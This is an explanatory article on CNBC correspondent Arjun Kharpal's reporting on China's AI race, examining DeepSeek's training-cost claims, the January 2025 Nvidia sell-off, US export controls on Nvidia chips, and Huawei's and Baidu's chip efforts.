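# Arjun Kharpal's CNBC reporting on China's AI race, DeepSeek and chip controls

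## Who is Arjun Kharpal, and what does his China coverage consist of?

Arjun Kharpal is the senior technology correspondent for CNBC, an American business news channel, and is based in London. He spent about three years from late 2018 in Guangzhou, in southern China, where he opened a CNBC bureau. He and his colleagues now cover the rivalry between American and Chinese AI developers, the rise of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, and the US rules on which chips China may buy.

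The description below relies on speaker biographies, podcast listings and other publishers' accounts of what CNBC reported, because CNBC's own articles were not available. Their absence matters most for judging tone and balance, because second-hand accounts usually keep a headline or striking quotation but often leave out the paragraph that qualified it.

### Career

Kharpal joined CNBC as an intern in London in July 2013, he told That's Mags, an English-language magazine in China, in 2020. According to an early biography from Advertising Week, a marketing conference, he spent two years as a news assistant and one as a reporter before becoming technology correspondent, and had also written for several British newspapers, including The Times and The Guardian. In those years he mostly covered large American companies and the growth of the technology business in Europe.

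Kharpal's interest in China began in London. He told the magazine that international media covered Chinese technology companies less than American ones, and that CNBC wanted to do more on China but did not yet know what form this would take. The World Economic Forum's *Arjun Kharpal* dates his move to Guangzhou to November 2018. The city is in what Chinese officials call the Greater Bay Area, which consists of Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong province. One of the nine is Shenzhen, home to Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips.

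Huawei was a large part of the story then. Kharpal and his colleagues interviewed its founder, Ren Zhengfei, at what he called "a testing time" for the company. They also interviewed Daniel Zhang, then chief executive of the online retailer Alibaba, around the 2018 Singles' Day shopping festival. Washington was trying to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G mobile networks. One of the five pieces on *Arjun Kharpal*, his author page at the London business newspaper City AM, is headlined "America has few options to take on Huawei in a 5G fight". In the 2020 interview he remarked on "the increasing politicization of technology" since his move. The pandemic had pushed the trade war out of the news, but he expected the dispute over 5G and AI to come back afterwards, and it did, in a harsher form.

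Kharpal left Guangzhou before DeepSeek was founded and has followed China's AI race mainly from London. SXSW London's *Arjun Kharpal*, a 2026 conference biography, puts his stay in Guangzhou at three years, which means he left around the end of 2021. The US introduced its first broad restrictions on AI chips for China in October 2022, and the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. The big stories during Kharpal's posting were Huawei, 5G and Alibaba. Covering the AI race from London is no great handicap, because contacts outlast a posting and the news comes largely from company announcements, rules published in Washington and share prices.

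### Formats

Kharpal writes for CNBC.com and reports on television programmes such as "Squawk Box Europe" and "Worldwide Exchange". China is one of several subjects he covers. Blockworks' *Arjun Kharpal* lists his subjects as Asia, the big technology companies, semiconductors, AI and cryptocurrency. He has also presented two feature series, "CNBC Tech: The Edge" and "Built for Billions". The first covers new technology, and the second is about how the largest technology companies "scale, monetize, and dominate markets", according to the programme description in TV Guide's *Built for Billions*.

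He also appears at conferences. London Tech Week's *Arjun Kharpal* lists him for a main-stage session on 10 June 2025, "Democratising AI; Why Our Future Must Be Built Together". In sessions like this, the journalist asks the questions, but the organiser picks the theme and the guests, and has little reason to invite people who will embarrass its speakers.

Guests get the most time on Kharpal's podcasts. CNBC described *Beyond The Valley* as covering technology "outside the Silicon Valley". Its episodes included one on DeepSeek and one on 7 November 2025 in which Kharpal talked to a founder of the Indonesian payments company Xendit about cross-border transfers in Asia. In January 2026 CNBC turned the same feed into *The Tech Download*, which Kharpal presents with his colleague Steve Kovach. The Apple listing for *The Tech Download* shows 115 episodes, but these come from both programmes because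 the feed goes back to 2018. Early guests on *The Tech Download* included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, whose episode ran for 33 minutes.

The show's premise changed along with its name. A Chinese company could get onto "Beyond the Valley" simply by being interesting and from outside California. "The Tech Download" covers one topic per season and explains "what it means for your portfolio, your business and the global economy". That phrase is publicity copy, and producers do not choose every guest by it, but it fairly describes what a business channel is for.

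### What a business audience wants from China

For a viewer who owns shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, a story about Chinese AI is useful if it helps answer questions such as whether Washington will let Nvidia sell to Chinese customers, whether Huawei can replace it there, and whether everyone will need fewer chips if a Chinese laboratory trains a good model cheaply. These are serious questions, and a reporter who pursues them will learn a lot about the industry, but they also shape what the story is about, whom it quotes and what it compares. How carefully a Chinese laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities, or what ordinary people in China do with them, will probably get less airtime because it has no obvious effect on share prices.

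CNBC is not the only outlet to do this. When Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, set out to correct American misconceptions about Chinese AI in November 2026, Fortune put the profit motive in its headline, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

An interview can also move the market. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with a language model), was "definitely the next ChatGPT". Fortune (2026) reported that shares in MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, then jumped by more than 20%. Huang had not praised either company, but investors made the connection within hours. Model releases can also move markets. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers the response to that model and to Kimi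 K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Interviews, and whose claim is whose

Much of this coverage consists of interviews with executives. An interview puts a powerful person's own words on the record with a known date, so anyone can hold them to those words later. It can also reveal a company's plans before any document does. But an interview alone can't establish whether the answers are true. The guest knows far more about the company than the interviewer, decides what to disclose, and nearly always has a financial interest in how the audience reacts.

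Unlike an interviewer, an investigative reporter starts with a question that the company may not want to answer, such as whether restricted chips have reached a Chinese laboratory through a third country. The reporter then looks for shipping records, former employees and rival accounts until the answer no longer depends on one person's word. This takes months and may yield nothing. An opinion columnist makes his or her own argument for readers to judge, whereas an interview presents the guest's argument.

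Huang is the obvious example, since he spoke about China so often. In a July 2026 interview with Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. Nvidia sells the hardware that runs such models, so it would have lost business under a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its large customers, argued the opposite and also had business to protect. Huang may well have been right. The interview shows what he wanted Washington to do, but judging whether the models are safe to use requires other evidence.

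Kharpal has said little about his craft. When That's Mags asked whether Ren or Zhang had been the better interview, he said he would have to be "very diplomatic" and praised both men's grasp of their industry. It was a light question in a light magazine feature, so his answer is weak evidence for a sceptic who suspects that he avoids judging people he may need to interview again. His answer about the pandemic is more telling. Huawei and Alibaba had produced software to read CT scans, and Kharpal said of its speed that "they're claiming it can be done in seconds", attributing the claim to the companies without endorsing it.

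Second-hand accounts of Kharpal's work tend to blur who said what. *It’s not good*, Gonzalez's article for Laptop Mag, quotes Huang telling "CNBC" at the Viva Technology conference in Paris that "Huawei has got China covered", but does not name the interviewer. *China’s key weapons in its AI battle with the U.S* (2025), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits a story on Huawei's chip clusters and China's cheap energy to CNBC and gives no byline. Kharpal could have written it, but so could several others, since his colleagues cover the same subjects. Deirdre Bosa, for example, presented a CNBC video on DeepSeek. On AI, other publishers name Kharpal as the interviewer of Hassabis and of the chief executive of Pony.ai, a Chinese driverless-car company. Beyond those two interviews, it is safer to credit CNBC. In every case, the claim itself belongs to the person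 who made it, not to the interviewer.

### The terms of the dispute

An AI chip is a processor used to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model means using those numbers to answer a request. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are good at it because they do many calculations at once. Huawei's competing line is called Ascend. People compare these chips by processing power, which is how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, and memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can fetch the numbers to work on. If a chip has plenty of one but little of the other, part of its hardware will be idle much of the time.

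The H20 is a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed for sale to China under earlier US rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants the restrictions to stay, estimates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power.

Those restrictions are US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. The main ones for AI date from October 2022 and October 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that they cover chips above certain performance thresholds, so weaker chips may fall outside the rules. This is why a product like the H20 could exist. The most notable of the controlled tools are the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Without them, a country finds it much harder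 to make its own substitutes for the chips it cannot buy.

The same paper points to a weakness in the controls. They work only if someone can track where a chip ends up after its sale, notice when a middleman in a third country passes it on, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power over the internet or connecting many weaker chips. The rules alone don't provide these abilities, so a report that the US has banned a chip doesn't show how many of those chips are running in China.

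DeepSeek is best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Executives and journalists often call such models "open-source," as Huang did to Axios, although a developer can release the weights and keep the training data private. A company in Texas can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without sending any data to China. Chip controls don't prevent this because they restrict chips going into China, not model files coming out.

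A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Given an algebra problem, it writes out its working and may go back to correct a mistake before stating a result. This tends to help with mathematics and programming, but generating the working takes more computing power per question, so even a cheap reasoning model can need many chips. At the start of 2025, DeepSeek had a reasoning model, R1, and a model without that design, V3. Mok's Stanford University essay *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* matched R1 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

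Such comparisons are about the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier moves, often within months, so a model that reaches it in January may be well behind by summer. A claim such as "China has caught up" therefore needs a date and the name of the American model being compared. It also matters whether that model was the best its maker had or only the best it had released.

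## How did the coverage treat DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. That figure had been public for about a month before it frightened investors around the world. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025.

Two days after that, AI shares were still rising. President Trump had just announced Stargate, a private plan to spend what he said would be $500 billion on AI infrastructure. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, and investors sold AI shares. Nvidia's fell just under 17%. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss in market value at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day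 record for a Wall Street stock, which Nvidia had also set. Other outlets' figures differ by a few billion dollars.

Shares in companies that sell chips fell much further than shares in companies that buy them. Broadcom lost 17.4% and Marvell 19.1%, while Microsoft lost 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, 4.2%. This fits the fear that Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, described that day, that a cheaper way to build models "could mean less demand for chips". A chip buyer such as Microsoft might even save money if that happened.

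### The podcast episode

CNBC's "Beyond the Valley" covered the story three days later in a 31-minute episode called "DeepSeek: Has a Chinese company opened a new chapter for AI?" According to the episode listing, CNBC's *DeepSeek* (2025), American companies had dominated AI and people believed those companies had to spend billions of dollars to stay ahead, but DeepSeek's model had put that belief in doubt.

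Kharpal probably presented the episode, but the listings don't name a presenter. CNBC names him on the episodes just before and just after it, and he and his colleague Tom Chitty presented most of the episodes in the second half of 2024. One of those, a half-hour episode from September 2024, four months before the market fall, was about what China was doing in AI while American firms such as Nvidia got the attention.

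The listing is more careful than much of what people wrote that week. It describes the model as "reportedly" cheap and says it "seems" to perform about as well as OpenAI's. It treats the effect on chip spending and the threat to American firms as open questions, and announces a discussion of the restrictions on DeepSeek's chatbot. Its weakest phrase is that DeepSeek caused "a stock market collapse". "Collapse" is too strong for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which fell 3.1% that Monday. It would be fairer for the Philadelphia index of chip stocks, which fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020.

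The larger problem is the contrast between billions of dollars and "a fraction of the cost", because the two sums measure different things.

### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek's researchers calculated the figure from the 2.788 million GPU hours it took to train V3, where a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. They multiplied those hours by $2, their assumed hourly rental price for the Nvidia H800 chips they used. Almost all of the hours went on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large collection of text. The rest went on teaching V3 to handle longer documents and to respond in ways that people prefer.

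The researchers wrote in the same report that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments are trial runs that remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. The total also excludes salaries and the full cost of buying the chips and building the data centres. On 28 January, two days before the podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in Sheehan and Winter-Levy's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that the figure "almost certainly only captures the marginal cost", meaning the extra cost of one more training run for a company that already has the machines and staff.

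Some people went further and suspected DeepSeek of lying. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by a research group that studies trends in AI computing, gives good reasons to reject this. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them at a time. Of its 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion are active for any one token. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

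6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported pre-training on 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about 55 days. The chips had to run at only about 23% of their top speed to finish in that time. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, on the high side for a model of this design.

The $5.576 million figure is also for V3, not R1, the model that caused the excitement. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them, for instance by running the code or checking the final number. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely. The first result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers then added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and trained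 in several further stages. Epoch AI estimated that all this added about $1 million, but said the figure was as likely to be too high as too low because DeepSeek had not stated how many questions it used at each step.

Journalists often treated the two models as one. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter with several contributors, included the claim that DeepSeek's new model had cost under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent developing o1. That compares the cost of V3's final training run with the cost of developing another company's reasoning model. The CNBC listing similarly applies the phrase "a fraction of the cost" to DeepSeek's latest model.

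Comparing one training run with another is fairer, and DeepSeek still does well. Winter-Levy noted that Meta had used more than 16,000 chips to train its latest system, about eight times as many as DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing as V3 and performed clearly worse. These efficiency gains are large, but much smaller than the gap between $6 million and Stargate's $500 billion.

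Some of the gain also came from V3's later release. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that GPT-4o, the model people compared with V3, dated from May 2024. It cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a seven-month delay would by itself cut the requirement to a little under half.

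### 2,000 chips or 50,000?

Patel and colleagues also supplied the number that sceptics quoted most. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and put the total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. People often repeated the chip figure as "50,000 H100s", after the best-known Hopper chip, but they had warned against that reading. They estimated about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many H20s on order. The H800 can do as much arithmetic as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because Nvidia designed it to comply with US export controls.

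The two counts are compatible. Pre-training V3 took about 2,000 chips, while 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips DeepSeek could use for any purpose. DeepSeek shared the larger stock with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used the chips for trading, research, training and answering users' questions. A company needs that larger stock to find out which designs work. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs during a long conversation. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024 and kept it in V3.

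DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips is better supported than the figure of 50,000. DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check its claim with arithmetic. The 50,000 figure is an outside firm's estimate, and the firm sells the detailed model behind it. The estimate may be roughly right, but it should usually have been reported with more uncertainty.

Analysts disagree about the computing power used for R1. Patel and colleagues argued that its makers kept quiet about this because disclosure would have shown that they had more chips than was popularly believed. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that the main stage of reinforcement learning could have run on the same 2,048 chips in roughly a week. Epoch AI's account is easier to trust because it showed its working, although it had to take one important input from DeepSeek's earlier research.

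### Do cheaper models mean fewer chips?

Even if DeepSeek was as efficient as its admirers thought, the effect on Nvidia depends on how customers respond. Demand for AI computing is the number of tasks people give to AI multiplied by the computing each task takes. If each task takes a tenth as much computing as before and the number of tasks stays the same, demand falls by 90%. If people ask for ten times as many tasks, demand stays where it was. If lower prices lead them to ask for thirty times as many, it triples.

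Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in line with the computing required, total computing grows when the elasticity is above one and shrinks when it is below one. When greater efficiency raises total consumption, the effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal. Jeremy Kahn made this argument in Nusca's newsletter the day after the crash, saying that many large organisations had held back from AI because it was expensive to run, so cheaper models could open up many new uses.

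Matt Sheehan, Winter-Levy's colleague at Carnegie, described both possibilities and called the long-term effect "deeply uncertain". That was reasonable in January 2025, when nobody had measured the elasticity.

A laboratory that learns to train a model for less can keep its budget and train a better one. Patel and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected this. Reasoning models also need extra computing for every answer. Nvidia relied on this point on the day of the crash, when it praised DeepSeek as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). Nvidia would naturally favour this interpretation, but reasoning models do work this way.

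However, chip demand could grow without all of it going to Nvidia, whose lead was greatest in training. If cheap models shifted spending towards running models, rivals such as AMD and Groq, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, would have a better chance. Kahn answered that Nvidia could lose market share and still sell more. As a hypothetical example, 60% of a $200 billion market is more than 90% of a $100 billion one.

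The first evidence pointed to rising demand. Patel and colleagues reported within days that DeepSeek's models were already affecting H100 and H200 prices, under a headline that described H100 pricing as "soaring". They thought the Jevons paradox was also being oversold, but that it was closer to the truth than talk of a glut. This evidence was only a hint, because a few days of higher prices could simply have come from companies rushing to try R1.

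### Was it an overreaction?

On 10 February, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek's cost claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because it seemed to cover only the final round of training, as Sun and Mackenzie reported in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (2025). He also rejected the idea that DeepSeek had overturned the economics of AI development. Two days later he reportedly told his employees that he was not worried about DeepSeek, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis ‘Calm and Confident’ About AI Strategy*.

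Hassabis was right about what the number covered, though DeepSeek's researchers had already said so. He added that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek, saying "We just don't talk about it very much", but gave no figures that anyone could check. Alphabet had just announced plans for $75 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 and did not cut them, which is better evidence of what Google believed.

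Hassabis put it more strongly a year later, calling the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction" in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at Davos, according to second-hand accounts. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. Hassabis runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so his opinion alone shouldn't settle the matter.

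Nvidia's share price partly supports him, although the recovery took months. On 12 February 2025 the shares were still more than 11% below their January high, and BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares no longer bulletproof as DeepSeek fears linger* (2025) noted that investors, who had usually rushed to buy after a fall, were holding back. By that summer the shares had passed the old high. The recovery doesn't prove that the sellers were foolish, because in January they had to put a price on the chance that chip demand would shrink. Nvidia's value had also risen so fast that Sheehan did not find a fall very surprising.

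Investors did misread the news itself. The cost figure was a month old and described one training run, and people in the field already knew that models were getting cheaper. Patel and colleagues observed that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, with comparable results on the few tests it published, and that hardly anyone had noticed. They thought the surprise was that R1 came from China, which the title of CNBC's episode also emphasised.

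DeepSeek's later models suggest that efficiency did not reduce its need for chips. In April 2026 it released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computing per token as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and 10% as much memory to hold the conversation. Yet V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, its pre-training took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's. DeepSeek's researchers still judged that it trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months.

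DeepSeek also planned to double what developers pay at peak hours once it officially released V4, due in mid-July 2026. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported the plan and compared it to electricity pricing. The increase suggests that DeepSeek had few idle chips at busy times, since it would otherwise have had little reason to discourage customers.

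## What does the coverage say about US chip controls and China's own chips?

Chinese labs still wanted more chips after they learned to train models cheaply, and the best chips came from Nvidia. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government changed its rules several times on which chips China could buy. From 2025, the Chinese government also began rejecting some of them.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800 instead, until the US restricted those a year later, as Gonzalez recounts. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had still been able to sell in China. Nvidia had few other buyers for the chip, so it expected to write off $5.5 billion, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia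 chips* (Dyos, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion, but Nvidia also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter, as the Californian television station KEYT reported.

Three months later, the administration told Nvidia it could ship the H20 again, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But Chang and Li, in *China turns to Baidu's Kunlun as AI chip constraints intensify*, mention reports that Chinese officials had urged the country's companies not to use the chip.

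In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US changed its licensing policy to let officials consider each application separately. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

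Few of the chips reached China. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had earned nothing from the licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 for each company, still had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Reuters was reporting that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

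On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales covered the entire estimated Hong Kong stock of 600,000 chips, the price would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of that stock as sales, or the estimate is too high.

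Kress gave no reason for the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) suggests that Nvidia gave up the business rather than risk angering Washington. That is possible, but Beijing's refusal to let the chips into China would explain the halt just as well.

The same week, the US moved to limit the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the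 number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because middlemen there might pass the chips on.

As of early December 2026, the US still bans Nvidia's most advanced chips from China. It permits some H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia is not selling any there.

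### Huang's case on CNBC

Jensen Huang told CNBC on 12 June 2025, at the Viva Technology conference in Paris, that Huawei had China "covered". Dealership Guy's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, from a newsletter for car dealers, names Arjun Kharpal as the interviewer. The article reports only Huang's remarks about driverless cars, but the channel, conference and day of the week match, so this is almost certainly the same interview. The interview can therefore be credited to Kharpal by name, like those with Hassabis and Pony.ai.

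Huang argued that if American companies couldn't sell to China, Chinese customers would buy from Huawei. Their money would pay for better Huawei chips, and their programmers would write software for those chips instead of for Nvidia's. Once the chips and software were good enough, Huawei would sell both to other countries. The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* reports his view that anyone who wants American technology to win worldwide should not give up half of the world's AI researchers. He accepted that American technology was a generation ahead but worried that the lead would not last if the programmers went elsewhere.

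Nvidia had a financial stake in this argument, since it expected the H20 restrictions to cost it $8 billion of revenue in the quarter then under way. Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, told Bloomberg much the same as Huang, but Arm was reportedly preparing its own AI chip and would also gain from open markets.

Huang returned to CNBC in May 2026 and said of Huawei, "We've really largely conceded that market to them", as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. Sara Eisen interviewed him, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). Earlier that month another CNBC presenter, Becky Quick, had questioned him at a conference, as the transcript in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026) shows. He said there that China should not have Nvidia's latest chips, so he wasn't asking for an end to all controls.

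CNBC was one of many outlets Huang spoke to. On the day of the Paris interview, he also told CNN that the controls were not achieving their goals, and in May 2026 he told Fox Business that China had "all the chips they need" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). CNBC also broadcast the government's side. Three days before the Paris interview, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told the channel that the US would keep its curbs on Nvidia's "very, very high-end" chips.

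Part of Huang's claim has held up well. By his own figures, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95% to 50% by May 2025. A year later, the company expected no data-centre revenue from China.

Huang's explanation of the cause is weaker. When he told Eisen that he had conceded the market, the US had already licensed the H200, and Nvidia was waiting for Beijing. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the press that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If so, lifting the remaining American controls would not bring Nvidia's market back. Huang could answer that Beijing decided not to depend on American suppliers because of the controls. They surely made Beijing's effort more urgent, but China had set up a national fund for its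 chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of them.

### How much Huawei can make

Two days before the Paris interview, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. He said that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements and that the company's single chips were still a generation behind. Huang, a rival, had rated Huawei more highly a month earlier, telling Bloomberg that its chip was perhaps similar to the H200. Huang's case for selling to China was stronger if Huawei was a serious competitor, and Huawei might attract fewer American sanctions if it seemed less advanced.

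Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't make enough good chips to replace the ones Nvidia would sell. Wccftech cites estimates, without naming their source, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's total computing power would be only 4% of Nvidia's even if it made two million chips in 2026. The power of each chip accounts for a factor of five in that 25-fold gap, so the number of chips must account for the other factor of five. By these estimates, Huawei would still have only about a fifth of Nvidia's total computing power if its chips were as powerful as Nvidia's.

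The chip shortage starts with manufacturing. Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes them, because US rules keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older machines use 193-nanometre light, which is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits each of these patterns across several exposures and lines each one up with the last.

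This works, but every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 60 large chips. If 80% of them work, the factory gets 48 chips, and if 30% work, it gets 18 for roughly the same expense. (These percentages are illustrative.) The older process also produces less efficient circuits, so the chips need more electricity for the same arithmetic. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them together, and China's cheap power lowers the electricity bill. But chip supply is still a constraint, and large clusters need more chips.

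In a November 2026 comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of power, so Epoch AI attributed the gap to Huawei's much smaller output of chips and their lower energy efficiency. Comparing single sites doesn't measure either country's total. Chinese companies may spread their chips over more sites, and they also rent computing abroad. Still, the size of the gap suggests that Huawei has replaced Nvidia only in market share.

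Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Huang judged the controls by who sells chips in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the controls' purpose is to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models. Both sides could be right, because Huawei could win every customer in China and still leave them all short of chips.

There are signs of such a shortage. Reuters reported growing demand for computing power among Chinese companies, and US authorities have broken up several operations that smuggled Nvidia chips into the country. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed China to buy. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export rules, suggested that some of the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If the report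 is right, the controls have serious gaps, and Chinese developers went to some trouble to avoid relying on Huawei, which doesn't fit with Huang's remark that they had all the chips they needed.

Huang's warning about the long run is harder to test. Sales today do pay for better designs later, and the estimates of Huawei's output cover only the next year or so. After that, Huawei's progress will depend heavily on whether SMIC can get or build better tools. The case for restricting chipmaking tools is therefore stronger than the case for restricting any particular Nvidia chip, because selling China an H200 does not help SMIC make one.

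### Baidu's Kunlunxin

Like Huawei, the Chinese search company Baidu designs AI chips. On 28 November 2025 CNBC reported that Baidu was becoming a key supplier through its chip unit, Kunlunxin, and was filling the gap Nvidia had left in the market. DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site, summarised the report, as did Chang and Li, but neither summary names the CNBC author.

Baidu had announced a five-year plan two weeks earlier. According to *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (Fan, 2025), the M100, a chip for running models, would arrive in early 2026. The M300, for both training and running them, would follow in early 2027. Baidu uses its chips alongside Nvidia's in its own data centres and also sells them. China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, had chosen Baidu as a supplier that year.

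The numbers in the CNBC report came from banks. JPMorgan forecast that Baidu's chip sales would grow sixfold to 8 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion, in 2026, which implies a small base of about 1.3 billion yuan. Macquarie valued Baidu's Kunlun chip business at about $28 billion. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025) cited people who put its value at $3 billion or more. By June 2026, Kunlunxin was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a target valuation of $50 billion. Valuations this far apart within seven months mostly reflect investors' mood.

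The M100, the first new chip, is late. Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reported in November that Baidu expected the chip to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, so most of Kunlunxin's 2026 sales must have come from older products such as the P800.

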